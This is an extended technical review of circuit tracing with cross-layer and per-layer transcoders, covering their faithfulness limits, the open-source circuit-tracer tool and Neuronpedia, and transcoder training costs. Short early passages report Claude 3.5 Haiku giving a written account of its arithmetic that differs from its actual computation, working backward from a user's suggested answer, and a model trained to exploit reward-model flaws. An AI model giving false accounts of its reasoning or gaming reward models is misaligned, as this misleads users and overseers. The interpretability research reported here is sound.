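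Another case concerns made-up answers. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies that it does not know of such a person. The graph suggests that refusing is the default. Features for "can't answer" are active in any conversation with a user, and features for familiar people or known answers switch them off. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a sport, apparently at random. However, activating "unknown name" features on the same question about Michael Jordan did not make it refuse, so the explanation is incomplete.

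This case also shows why it matters that graphs leave out inactive features. When the model is asked about Michael Jordan, the important fact is that its "can't answer" features are off, so the graph omits them. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown names, then added them by hand.

Some of the cases compare what Haiku writes about its reasoning with what it computes. After answering 36+59, Haiku explained that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the graph shows a different one. A harder problem required Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user suggested a final answer of 4, and Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph showed a path in which Haiku divided the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8. Suppressing the features on that path moved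 the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently ended at the new one.

They also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the flaws of reward models, the systems that score outputs during training. One feature for those flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only 1 of 100 controls with the same text and no conversation format. The model tended to add a verse about the poem it had just written. Suppressing that flaw feature and related ones reduced the probability of that verse from about 48% to 12%. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, so the experiment does not show that the method would find an unknown goal.

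### Missing and overly narrow features

Sometimes the graph contains too little to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Such text is unlike most of the CLT's training data. The problem also occurs with more ordinary prompts. The joint survey by Lindsey and colleagues reports that error nodes block the important circuits in many cases.

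Error nodes at least make the gap visible. Larger CLTs can reduce it, but they tend to worsen another problem, which is that features can be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found that each "say during" feature was active on only some of them. The features became less general as the CLT grew.

A specific feature can also take over some of the cases a general feature would otherwise cover, leaving the general feature to represent something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". A reader who sees only the specific feature in a graph can't tell that a broader concept exists.

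Supernodes are a workaround that lets a researcher treat ten "say during" features as one. But someone has to group the features for each prompt, and another prompt may activate a different ten, which makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues see more promise in networks that learn broad and narrow features together, such as "Matryoshka" sparse autoencoders.

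Narrow features can also suggest a mechanism the model doesn't use. In a model finding a rhyme for "bent", the joint survey reports features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", as well as one for the correct ending, "-ent". The model may combine several rough rules, or the transcoder may have split one rule into pieces, and the graph looks the same in both cases.

### A lookup table or a helix

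The addition example faces a related objection. In the same period, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found no lookup table. Instead, they found that the models represent a number a approximately as a linear combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

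The first term grows steadily with the number and the others trace circles. Combining the line with a circle gives a helix. The circle with T = 10, for example, encodes the last digit, because 6, 16 and 26 are all at the same point on it.

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the models add by rotating these circles, as a clock hand at 9 moves forward 6 hours to reach 3. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

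To test the helix by patching, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, inserted a representation of the right number, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. The model's own full vector raised it by 8.34 at the best layer, the nine-term helix by 7.21, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. Removing the helix directions hurt the model's performance about as much as removing the whole vector. This is strong evidence that the helix matters for addition. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it may not be the only way the models represent numbers.

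The joint survey uses this example to argue that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Training rewards a transcoder for predicting the right output from few active features, but not for keeping 35, 36 and 37 next to each other on a curve. A graph of one prompt makes this worse, because a helix is a relation between the representations of many numbers and a graph for 36+59 contains only two of those numbers.

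Ameisen and colleagues reply that the two accounts mostly agree. In both, the model computes the size and the last digit separately and combines them at the end, and some CLT features have activity plots similar to those of the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied. The CLT also contains features that the helix does not describe well, such as one for numbers starting with 95. But Ameisen and colleagues concede that some of their less important features may be artefacts of an underlying periodic code.

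The studies looked at different models, so they can't settle which description fits Haiku. But a lookup table could well be a helix cut into pieces. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) would count this mainly as a failure of simplicity, because the transcoder describes the right mechanism in too many parts. A failure of faithfulness is more serious because the transcoder then uses a different mechanism from the model.

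### When the transcoder skips a step

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology. Findings in mice apply to people only where the two species work alike, and a graph likewise explains the original model only if the replacement model is faithful to it.

Georg Lange and colleagues built a case where the right answer is known, in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. Their toy network has four inputs, each +1 for true or −1 for false, and computes

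(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They set the weights of the network by hand so that it needs two steps. Four neurons in the first layer compute

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1 and f is 0. One neuron in the second layer then computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

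which is 1 only if both XORs are true. A faithful graph should therefore run from the inputs to e, f, g and h, and from those to i.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, with an average of only about one active feature per layer. But with enough pressure towards sparsity, it used no second-layer features, and eight first-layer features produced the outputs of both layers. Four each recognised one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final result. The other four each detected that one XOR was false and cancelled the corresponding values. The CLT's graph therefore goes directly from the inputs to i, although removing the link between the two layers would break the real network. PLTs trained on the same network did find the second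 step.

The cause is the same discount in the sparsity penalty that lets a CLT merge seven Copenhagen features into one.

Evidence from real language models is less direct. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 small with about 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers throughout. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the top output came from features in the first two layers, while the PLTs' contribution grew steadily with depth. Skipped steps would produce this pattern, but so would harmless merging, because a CLT assigns a merged feature to the earliest layer where it appears.

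Zhuo and colleagues found a weaker version of the pattern in Qwen3-8B. Layer 3 of their CLT had 13.8 active features per token, nearly as many as the peak in the middle layers, even though early layers are easy to reconstruct. They regard this as consistent with Lange's argument, but the shift towards early layers was only partial.

The most concrete example is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The PLT graph contains features for forms of the word "sell" and a more general group for lists of present-tense verbs. The general group was active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing it changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to this group in the CLT graph, where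 the prediction looks like pure memorisation of one text. In the PLT graph, general grammar appears to contribute much of the prediction, with memory adding a correction. The interventions show that the general features affect the output, which favours the PLT account, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit.

Readers raised two main objections to the study. One pointed out that a single layer could compute this Boolean function and asked whether the missing step matters. Lange replied that a CLT is meant to show how the original network solved the task, and the original used two steps. Another reader wanted to see the CLT give wrong outputs on inputs other than +1 and −1, arguing that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions in new situations. Lange agreed that this would be a useful test but considers faithfulness a stronger requirement.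 Two programs can both multiply any pair of numbers correctly while using different methods, such as repeated addition and long multiplication.

The second reader's test seems more useful in practice. People want a faithful explanation largely to predict what a model will do on inputs they haven't tried, and a lookup table for 16 cases is likely to fail on a seventeenth.

Lange and colleagues suggest removing this discount by adding up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, as Anthropic had done for crosscoders, instead of joining the vectors and taking the length of the result. They had not tried this, but Jakob Hansen had while training CLTs for Qwen 3. He reported in the comments that it made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers and made the tanh penalty harder to tune. The change may have had little effect because the tanh already brings the penalty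 for a strongly active feature close to its maximum under either formula.

Lange and colleagues also suggest limiting how many layers ahead a feature can write. This would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, though Anthropic's crosscoder experiments had found that shorter ranges reduce performance. To check an existing CLT, they recommend cutting the link between two layers in the original model. If the behaviour persists, the later layer was probably repeating the earlier one. If it disappears, the model needed the intermediate step, and a graph that omits it is wrong.

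Going back to PLTs removes this shortcut but doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Olah trained an ordinary transcoder to imitate a layer that replaces each input with its absolute value, and it learned the correct features. Then he made one data point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder added a feature that detected this point and produced the whole output at once. That is sparser than using three separate features, but the original layer processes this point the same way as any other.

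The mistake is visible in the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original layer, the first output depends only on the first input. Near the memorised point, the transcoder's first output also depends on the second and third. Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, and the memorising feature disappeared, though the neighbouring features remained slightly distorted. To save computation, he estimated the differences by comparing the Jacobians' effects on random vectors. He presents this as a preliminary result in a toy model, and doubts that a transcoder for a real language model should match the Jacobian exactly, because superposition adds many small dependencies that a readable description should leave out.

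## Running circuit tracing on an open model: circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia

Anthropic's two papers of March 2025 explained circuit tracing in detail, but no public code existed, and only Anthropic could run the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. On 29 May 2025 the company released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that computes attribution graphs for models with public weights. Michael Hanna of the University of Amsterdam and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as Anthropic Fellows. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) names Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, the first authors of the March papers, as their mentors. Decode Research connected the library to Neuronpedia. Johnny Lin led the work on the site, and Curt Tigges led the science.

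The release included the code, an interactive interface for viewing graphs, and a notebook with worked examples from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It also included some graphs that nobody had analysed yet, as starting points for other people. The Gemma graphs used PLTs that Google DeepMind had published in Gemma Scope.

The release did not include Claude's weights or the CLTs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The announcement mentions only open-weight models, and the library's list of supported models still had no version of Claude a year later. Neuronpedia lets anyone browse the Haiku graphs from Anthropic's papers (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*), but visitors can't trace a new prompt in Haiku or change one of its features. The explanations of Haiku therefore still depend on Anthropic's experiments, and outsiders can test only whether similar mechanisms appear in other models.

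Many researchers were studying single features, but few were connecting them into circuits, because the tools were hard to use and didn't work together. Hanna and colleagues built circuit-tracer to fill this gap. Earlier open-source work had gone no further than models with 2 billion parameters. It also required users to build a dataset and choose a performance measure before they could find a circuit, whereas circuit-tracer requires only one prompt.

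### Choosing a model and its transcoders

A basic run takes three lines of Python:

```
from circuit_tracer import ReplacementModel, attribute
model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained("google/gemma-2-2b", "gemma")
graph = attribute(model, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in")
```

The second line downloads Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma Scope transcoders and combines them into one object. The third computes the attribution graph.

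The library does not train transcoders, so the choice of model depends on which ones exist. The documentation for version 0.5.0, from spring 2026, lists these:

| Model | Available transcoders |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | PLTs from Gemma Scope, and CLTs with 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 1B | PLTs and a CLT |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | PLTs |
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | CLT |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | PLTs |

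Users can add their own transcoders by uploading the weights to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with a file that specifies where each transcoder reads and writes. They also have to collect the texts that activate each feature most, since the graph is unreadable without them.

Wider transcoders describe a model in more detail, but graphs made with them take more computing resources. For Gemma 3, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests that people drawing graphs may prefer transcoders with about 16,000 features per layer to those with 262,000, especially for the larger models.

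One of the library's demonstrations applies transcoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B to the instruction-tuned version. *CodeCircuit* (2026) also pairs the tuned model with Gemma Scope transcoders, in a study of code. Reusing the base model's transcoders avoids training a new set, but they may miss whatever the tuning changed. The earlier experiments with edited facts suggest checking the replacement score before trusting a graph made this way.

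The library can run a model through either of two existing packages. TransformerLens, the default, supports the most common model families. NNsight supports nearly any language model on Hugging Face, including Gemma 3, but is slower, uses more memory and lacks some functions.

### Setting limits on the graph

The number of active features grows in proportion to prompt length, and the table of effects between them grows with the square of that number. With 7,500 features, the table has about 56 million entries for pairs of features, and with 15,000 it would have 225 million.

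Hanna and colleagues therefore set a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes. The program selects these nodes by their estimated influence on the output, as Anthropic does for long prompts. It computes the effects on 256 target nodes at a time, so 7,500 features take about 30 batches. A smaller batch needs less memory but more passes. *CodeCircuit* uses up to 8,192 features in batches of 64, so a full graph takes 128 batches. It also skips prompts longer than 550 characters.

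circuit-tracer prunes the graph after attribution, using Anthropic's thresholds by default. A user who saves the full graph can prune it again at another threshold without rerunning attribution.

### Memory and running time

Memory is the main difficulty because a CLT is much larger than its model. With two bytes per parameter and the same number of features in each layer, the 2.5-million-feature CLT for Gemma 2 2B takes up about 167 GB, while the model needs about 5 GB.

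Decoder vectors make up about 93% of the CLT, but the program needs them only for features that are active on the prompt. It keeps the decoders on disk and loads parts of them onto the GPU when necessary. Hanna and colleagues write that a model with its transcoders then takes up about as much GPU memory as the model alone.

That is roughly right for the Gemma Scope transcoders, whose encoders add about 2 GB, but less accurate for the largest Gemma CLT, whose encoders would need more than 11 GB. Version 0.5.0 can also load encoders only when needed.

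Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B, the amount available for free on Google Colab, an online notebook service, and up to 40 GB for larger models. The largest model they tested for their November 2025 paper had 14 billion parameters, which take up about 28 GB at two bytes each. The later list includes a 27-billion-parameter model, so 14 billion is not a fixed limit of the method.

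Even a small CLT can fill a large GPU. *Circuit-Diff* used the CLT with 426,000 features on a 48 GB GPU, and memory was still the main constraint. The researchers loaded the CLT into about 96 GB of system RAM, then moved its decoders to the GPU in slices.

The library saves time mainly through Anthropic's method, which needs only one backward pass per target. Its paper contains no timings, so the available figures come from the people who use it:

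- On Neuronpedia, Lin describes a wait of a few seconds for a graph of Gemma 2 2B.
- *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* gives 14 to 24 minutes per circuit on one L4, a fairly modest data-centre GPU. This includes collecting further activations and grouping the features automatically.
- *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* gives 20 minutes for a simple question about an image, on a much faster H100.

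These jobs are too different to compare their speeds fairly. For example, an image occupies many token positions, which probably explains much of the last figure.

Testing a graph thoroughly can take far more computing than drawing it. One experiment in *Circuit-Diff* used 10.3 GPU-hours for 154,345 patching measurements, or about a quarter of a second each. In the study of probe prompting, swapping features between prompts in a single subject area took 17 hours on eight H100s. A researcher with one modest GPU can therefore trace a prompt and test a few supernodes, but testing many prompts systematically takes a lot of computing.

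### Labelling and grouping the nodes

The interface came from Ameisen and colleagues, who had built it for their own graphs. It has four panels. The first shows the whole pruned graph, with the prompt's tokens along the bottom. When the user clicks a node, a second panel lists its strongest inputs and outputs, and a third shows the texts that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The user pins important nodes to the fourth panel, where they form a smaller diagram.

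Holding down the G key and clicking on several nodes combines them into a supernode, which the user can name. The web address stores the pinned nodes, groups and names, so a researcher can share a finished diagram by sending a link.

Neuronpedia adds labels written by language models, so people don't have to read examples for every feature. These labels can be misleading. An older labelling method described feature 5943 in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B as a mixture of locations, political words and code. Lin and his colleagues then wrote a method that labels the same feature "cities". Their method also gives the labelling model the tokens a feature promotes and the tokens that follow the feature's strongest activations.

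The change was especially useful for features that mainly predict the next token. The older method labelled one of these "citation numbers", although the token after each of its strongest activations was an 8. The new label is "say 8". Lin warns that the method may be worse at recognising subtle patterns that span longer passages. It also uses only activations and promoted tokens, so a label is still a guess about what a feature does in a particular circuit.

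Neuronpedia also accepts graphs from other software if they follow its file format. By June 2025, Goodfire had uploaded a graph for GPT-2 small, and EleutherAI had uploaded one for a small four-layer model.

### The Dallas example in Gemma 2 2B

Hanna and colleagues published an annotated graph for the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B completes with "Austin". Their diagram contains 26 nodes, made up of the output, three words from the prompt and 22 features. They sorted 19 of the features into five supernodes. The layer numbers here start at zero:

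| Supernode | Features | Active on the word | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 5 | "capital" | 1 to 15 |
| State | 2 | "state" | 0 and 6 |
| Texas | 6 | "Dallas" | 4 to 20 |
| Preposition before a place name | 2 | "is" | 18 and 19 |
| Say a capital city | 4 | "is" | 7 to 21 |

The model already represents Texas when it processes the word "Dallas". The features that favour capital cities are active on the last word, where the model produces its answer. These features include feature 5943, which the new method labels "cities". Attention must then carry information about Texas from "Dallas" to the last word.

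The route through Texas is only part of the explanation, since Lindsey and colleagues also found direct paths from Dallas to Austin for a similarly worded prompt.

In August 2025, Neuronpedia added controls for changing features directly from the graph. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, used them to test the route through Texas:

| Change | Answer |
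|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "capital" supernode | Texas |
| Suppress the "Texas" supernode | Albany |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

If we suppress "capital", the model still has the state but no longer converts it into a city. If we suppress "Texas", the model still gives a state capital, but it gives Albany, the capital of New York. We would expect both results if Gemma stores the state and the request for its capital separately. Nothing in the graph points to Albany in particular, so the exact city is not a successful prediction.

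An answer of Sacramento is better evidence, because the hypothesis predicts that specific answer. Hanna and colleagues ran a more careful version of this test with the 2.5-million-feature CLT. They first made an attribution graph for the same question about Oakland and found California features in it. Then, in the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values. They used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21, a range late enough for all the changed features to have an effect.

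The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely next token at 30%, followed by "San" at 11%. The Texas features evidently influence which state's capital Gemma gives.

But the experiment does not show how much of the original answer came from the two-step route. Multiplying a feature by −4 removes its contribution and also pushes strongly in the opposite direction, which could overwhelm a direct link from Dallas to Austin that normally contributes to the answer. To compare the two routes, a researcher could set the Texas features to exactly zero and measure how much of the preference for "Austin" remains. The result would still be an estimate, because the transcoder may not capture all of the model's information about Texas.

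Lin calls his results "pretty strong evidence" for the circuit but not proof. That seems fair for the claim that a Texas step exists and affects the answer, but it would be too strong for the claim that Gemma gets the answer mainly through that step.

Anyone who repeats these tests in code also has to choose a patching method. The library defaults to iterative patching, one of Anthropic's methods, but also offers constrained patching, which Anthropic used for Haiku. Two people can therefore make the same change to the same feature and get different numbers if they use different methods.

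### Changing the language of an answer

The library can also keep a change in place while the model writes several words. Hanna and colleagues used this on the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), which Gemma 2 2B normally continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". Anthropic had found that Haiku represents an answer's meaning partly separately from its language. The Gemma graph likewise has one group of features for basketball and another for Spanish or other non-English text. The 13 language features are all active on the last word of the prompt, in layers 17 to 25.

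The researchers set the language features to −2 times their original values at every position except the start marker. Gemma then continued in English, with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed but the topic stayed the same, as expected from the graph. Jordan never played for the Celtics, so the continuation is false, but a single sample can't show whether the intervention caused the mistake.

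### Growth since the release

Neuronpedia users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June 2025, about two weeks after the release. The joint survey reported a total of more than 7,000 in early August. The rate fell from over 300 graphs a day to about 40, which suggests that many people tried the tool once when it was new. Both totals count only graphs made on the website, not those researchers computed on their own machines.

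At first, Neuronpedia could generate graphs only for Gemma 2 2B. In August 2025 it added Qwen3-4B, a model trained to write out its reasoning, but limited prompts for that model to 64 tokens. Most written reasoning is longer than that, so users could study only small parts of it. Version 0.2.0 of circuit-tracer, released at about the same time, added support for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and reduced memory use.

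Neuronpedia's November 2025 update, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, describes two additions that make graphs easier to check. The interface now displays replacement and completeness scores for the full graph and the user's smaller diagram. For Gemma 2 2B, users can also switch between the Gemma Scope PLTs and the Fellows' CLTs on the same prompt. A step that appears with only one of them may be a product of the transcoder.

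Version 0.3.1 followed in January 2026, adding the NNsight option and dozens of code tests (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). Users can now connect any model from Hugging Face's Transformers library by writing a short description of where its parts are, though they still need transcoders for it. Neuronpedia used this version to offer graphs for Gemma 3.

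In April 2026, Hanna and Zheng Zhao added support for Top-K transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, so that people could load a set of these transcoders from Meta. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced this in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, along with graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention features from OpenMOSS.

By May 2026, the Python Package Index listed version 0.5.0 of circuit-tracer. An account called Caerii published it, but the package page cites Decode Research's repository, so the version number may not match the official releases. Hanna's 2025 paper linked to a different repository, which suggests that Decode Research took over hosting the code. Hanna stayed involved after his fellowship project, and in July 2026 the Neuronpedia team thanked him for maintaining the library.

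Neuronpedia has also built a new program, interp-engine, to run all its public tools, including circuit tracing (Lin 2026, *Introducing*). Lin expects its speed to allow larger models and longer prompts. His main speed comparisons are for other tasks, however, so they don't show how much faster the site now generates graphs.

*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reported in June 2026 that more than 20 models were running live on Neuronpedia. That total covers all uses of the site, and only some of the models have the transcoders needed to generate a graph.

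In late November 2026, Neuronpedia still featured Circuit Tracer on its home page, with a menu label dating its last update to April. The page gave no new count of graphs. It listed Anthropic among the site's supporters, along with Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. Circuit tracing is still available and maintained, but it is no longer the main focus of the site's new work. The main announcements since April in the index of Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* have been about other ways of examining models, several of them also from Anthropic.

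## Choosing and training transcoders for an open model

If a model is not on circuit-tracer's list, users have to train transcoders for it before drawing a graph, or find a way to do without them. The best guide to the options is the August 2025 joint survey by Lindsey and colleagues, who trained many designs on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens for each. They then drew graphs for 260 prompts, compared the replacement scores at different values of L0, and checked the main results on Llama 3.2 1B.

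Both models are small, and the survey ranks designs mainly by replacement score. Its results are a good starting point for a larger model, but some may not hold there.

### CLT or PLT

CLTs had higher replacement scores than PLTs when a few hundred features or fewer were active per token, the range that gives readable graphs. The CLTs had 32,768 features per layer, a quarter of the PLTs' 131,072, so that both had about the same number of parameters. The CLTs also did better on Llama, but the survey describes the PLTs as "not dramatically worse".

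A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) probably does better because it needs fewer duplicate features, though part of its lead may come only from shorter paths, as on Anthropic's 18-layer model.

A researcher can train PLTs one layer at a time on a single GPU and retrain a bad layer without touching the others, whereas a CLT has to train on all layers at once. PLTs also can't take the cross-layer shortcuts that Lange and colleagues found. PLTs are the safer choice for a first attempt or for a question about the order of steps in a computation. A CLT is worth training when the graphs would otherwise be too large to read and several GPUs are available.

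The activation function matters less. JumpReLU gave the best CLTs, but it needs careful tuning because the sparsity coefficient, the constant inside the tanh and the learning rate interact. A bad combination leaves many features that never activate. TopK is easier to tune because it keeps only the K largest activations, so the researcher sets L0 directly. JumpReLU and TopK did about equally well for PLTs.

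The simplest version of TopK keeps the same number of features in each layer, but layers may need different numbers. The Google DeepMind contributors to the survey found that their networks generally used more features in later layers, except in the last few, where the number dropped sharply. BatchTopK is more flexible because it fixes only the average number of active features over a batch of tokens.

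McDougall and colleagues found a way to aim for a particular L0 with JumpReLU. Their penalty for Gemma Scope 2 is

λ × (2 / L*) × (L0 − L*)²

where L* is the target. The penalty is zero at the target and grows on both sides of it. It doesn't guarantee success, however. Zhuo and colleagues used this penalty for the JumpReLU CLT that missed its target on Qwen3-8B.

### Skip connections

A cheaper idea is to add a linear path to a PLT. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, from EleutherAI, introduced this design as the skip transcoder:

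y = W_2 TopK(W_1 x + b_1) + W_skip x + b_2

The first term is an ordinary transcoder. The second, W_skip x, handles the roughly linear part of the MLP layer, so the features only have to account for the rest. In Pythia-160M, replacing an MLP layer with an ordinary transcoder raised the model's loss by 1.23%, compared with 0.73% for a skip transcoder, both with 32 active features. The skip transcoder's automated interpretability scores were about the same or slightly higher. The EleutherAI researchers expected skip transcoders to give better circuits too, but did not test this.

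The linear paths gave good reason to expect this. For example, when a feature at layer 3 writes to the residual stream, the linear paths at layers 4, 5 and 6 pass on some of its output. The feature then affects the output of several MLP layers, much as a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature does, without a separate decoder for each layer.

On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues confirmed that skip connections reduced reconstruction error. But replacement scores did not improve, and were generally lower except when very few features were active. According to the survey, this is because the two measures treat the skip connection's linear path differently. Suppose the path at layer 6 contributes 10 units to an MLP output, of which 6 come from earlier features and 4 from earlier error nodes. All 10 units count as explained when measuring reconstruction error, but only the 6 from features count as explained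 in the replacement score, because the graph traces the other 4 back to errors. A linear path can therefore improve reconstruction without improving the replacement score, since it also carries earlier errors forward.

The results for skip connections are more favourable on newer models. On Llama 3.2 1B, they gave a net advantage, though a smaller one than CLTs did. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections reduced reconstruction error in Gemma 3 for both PLTs and CLTs. On one prompt, graphs with skip connections also needed fewer features to reach a given share of the total influence. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls skip connections "strictly beneficial".

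That is too strong as a general rule, because a single prompt is little evidence and a graph can need fewer features without tracing more of the output back to the input tokens. Still, GPT-2 is the only one of the three models where skip connections didn't help, and it is by far the oldest. For a recent model, I would train transcoders on one layer with and without the skip connection, then compare their graphs, since reconstruction error alone will favour the skip connection.

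The same caution applies to other design choices. Within one architecture, lower reconstruction error went with a higher replacement score, so reconstruction error is a convenient measure for tuning, but the relationship changed between architectures.

### Sharing weights between layers

Lindsey and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of decoder vectors in a CLT. In their incremental CLTs, all features with the same index share one decoder vector per target layer. If a_k is the list of activations computed at layer k, the prediction for layer m is

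ŷ_m = D_m (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_m)

An ordinary CLT needs a different decoder matrix for each term in the sum, which comes to 78 matrices for GPT-2's 12 layers. The incremental version needs 12. It can also keep a running total of the activations, so it takes no more computation than PLTs with the same number of features. It still uses more memory than PLTs, because training has to hold the activations of all layers until the backward pass.

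Incremental CLTs performed about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters, so sharing decoder vectors removed the advantage of a CLT. One possible reason is that sharing ties together features that have little in common. For example, feature 500 at layer 2 and feature 500 at layer 7 have to write the same vector to layer 9, even if they detect different things.

However, incremental CLTs with a skip connection did about as well as ordinary CLTs. The researchers were still investigating why. If the result holds on larger models, it would greatly reduce the resources a CLT requires, but it is too early to plan a large training run around it.

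They also tried giving each feature a single decoder vector for all layers, with adjustable scales and offsets. This saved parameters but not computation, and it did no better than the incremental version. The lack of improvement may be because a feature's direction often changes from layer to layer, as the crosscoder experiments had shown.

### Fine-tuning on the model's predictions

Transcoders learn to imitate MLP outputs, but a small error in an important direction can distort the model's predictions more than a large error elsewhere. One remedy is to train them to match the model's final predictions too.

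Lindsey and colleagues tried this on a set of skip PLTs for GPT-2. They replaced all the MLP layers at once, without adding the errors back, and measured the KL divergence between the modified model's predictions and the original's. It is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The fine-tuning reduced the sum of this divergence and the reconstruction error, scaled so that each counted equally.

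| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Unexplained variance | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The predictions improved a lot, the reconstruction hardly changed, and the graphs became slightly worse. The researchers suggest that reconstruction may have needed more weight in the loss.

Another possible reason is that the transcoders receive different inputs during fine-tuning and graph-building. During fine-tuning, each transcoder receives the flawed output of the ones before it and can learn to compensate for their mistakes. A local replacement model corrects those mistakes by adding the errors back, so the compensation is no longer useful. It may even have made the features less faithful to what the real MLP layer does.

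The fall of 0.018 comes from one set of transcoders and may not mean much, but it gives no reason to add this step if the aim is to draw graphs. The alternative of optimising the replacement score directly is difficult. Draye and colleagues tried it while developing CLT-Forge and found the training unstable and noisy.

### How many features to leave active

The sparsity penalty in training and pruning afterwards can both make a graph sparser. Lindsey and colleagues trained transcoders with different values of L0, pruned their graphs by different amounts, and compared graphs of the same final size. The best graphs came from transcoders with an L0 about 5 to 10 times higher than the final number of features per token. This suggests training for an L0 of 100 to 200 to get about 20 features per token in the finished graph.

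Training applies the sparsity penalty before a researcher has chosen which output to study, so the penalty may suppress a weak feature that matters for one particular prompt. Whatever that feature would have explained then goes into an error node. Pruning happens after the researcher has chosen the output, so it can keep a weak feature that strongly influences that output.

Pruning alone doesn't work well either, because with thousands of active features, influence is spread so thinly that a small graph omits most of it. The survey, like Anthropic, counts pruned features as errors.

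Anthropic's default thresholds reduce the number of nodes in a graph about tenfold, which is at the upper end of this range. The rule comes mainly from small models and long lists of short prompts, so the exact factor could differ for other models and prompts.

### Storage, memory and speed

Training needs the input and output of every MLP layer for every token. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, so at two bytes per number, one token takes

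16 × 2 × 2,048 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

A billion tokens take up about 131 terabytes, which matches the survey's figure of more than 130. That much data can be stored in the cloud, but moving it out is very expensive, so the GPUs have to be where the data is stored.

The alternative is to run the language model during training and discard the activations after use. This needs almost no disk space, but the model has to be run again for every training run. Storing activations makes more sense for someone who plans to train several transcoders on the same text. Draye and colleagues reduce the storage by a factor of up to 3.6 by rounding each number to eight bits and compressing the result. The rounding introduces a reconstruction error of 12.5% in the stored activations, which is large enough to matter when the transcoder's own error may be 20 or 30%.

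GPU memory is the next limit. The largest part of it goes to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which keeps two running averages for every parameter. Lindsey and colleagues could store the parameters in 16 bits, but training generally became unstable unless Adam's averages were kept in 32. The CLT that Draye and colleagues trained for Llama 3.2 1B has about 20 billion parameters by my count. At those precisions, the parameters take up about 41 GB and Adam's averages another 163 GB, which together require at least three 80 GB GPUs, even before gradients and activations.

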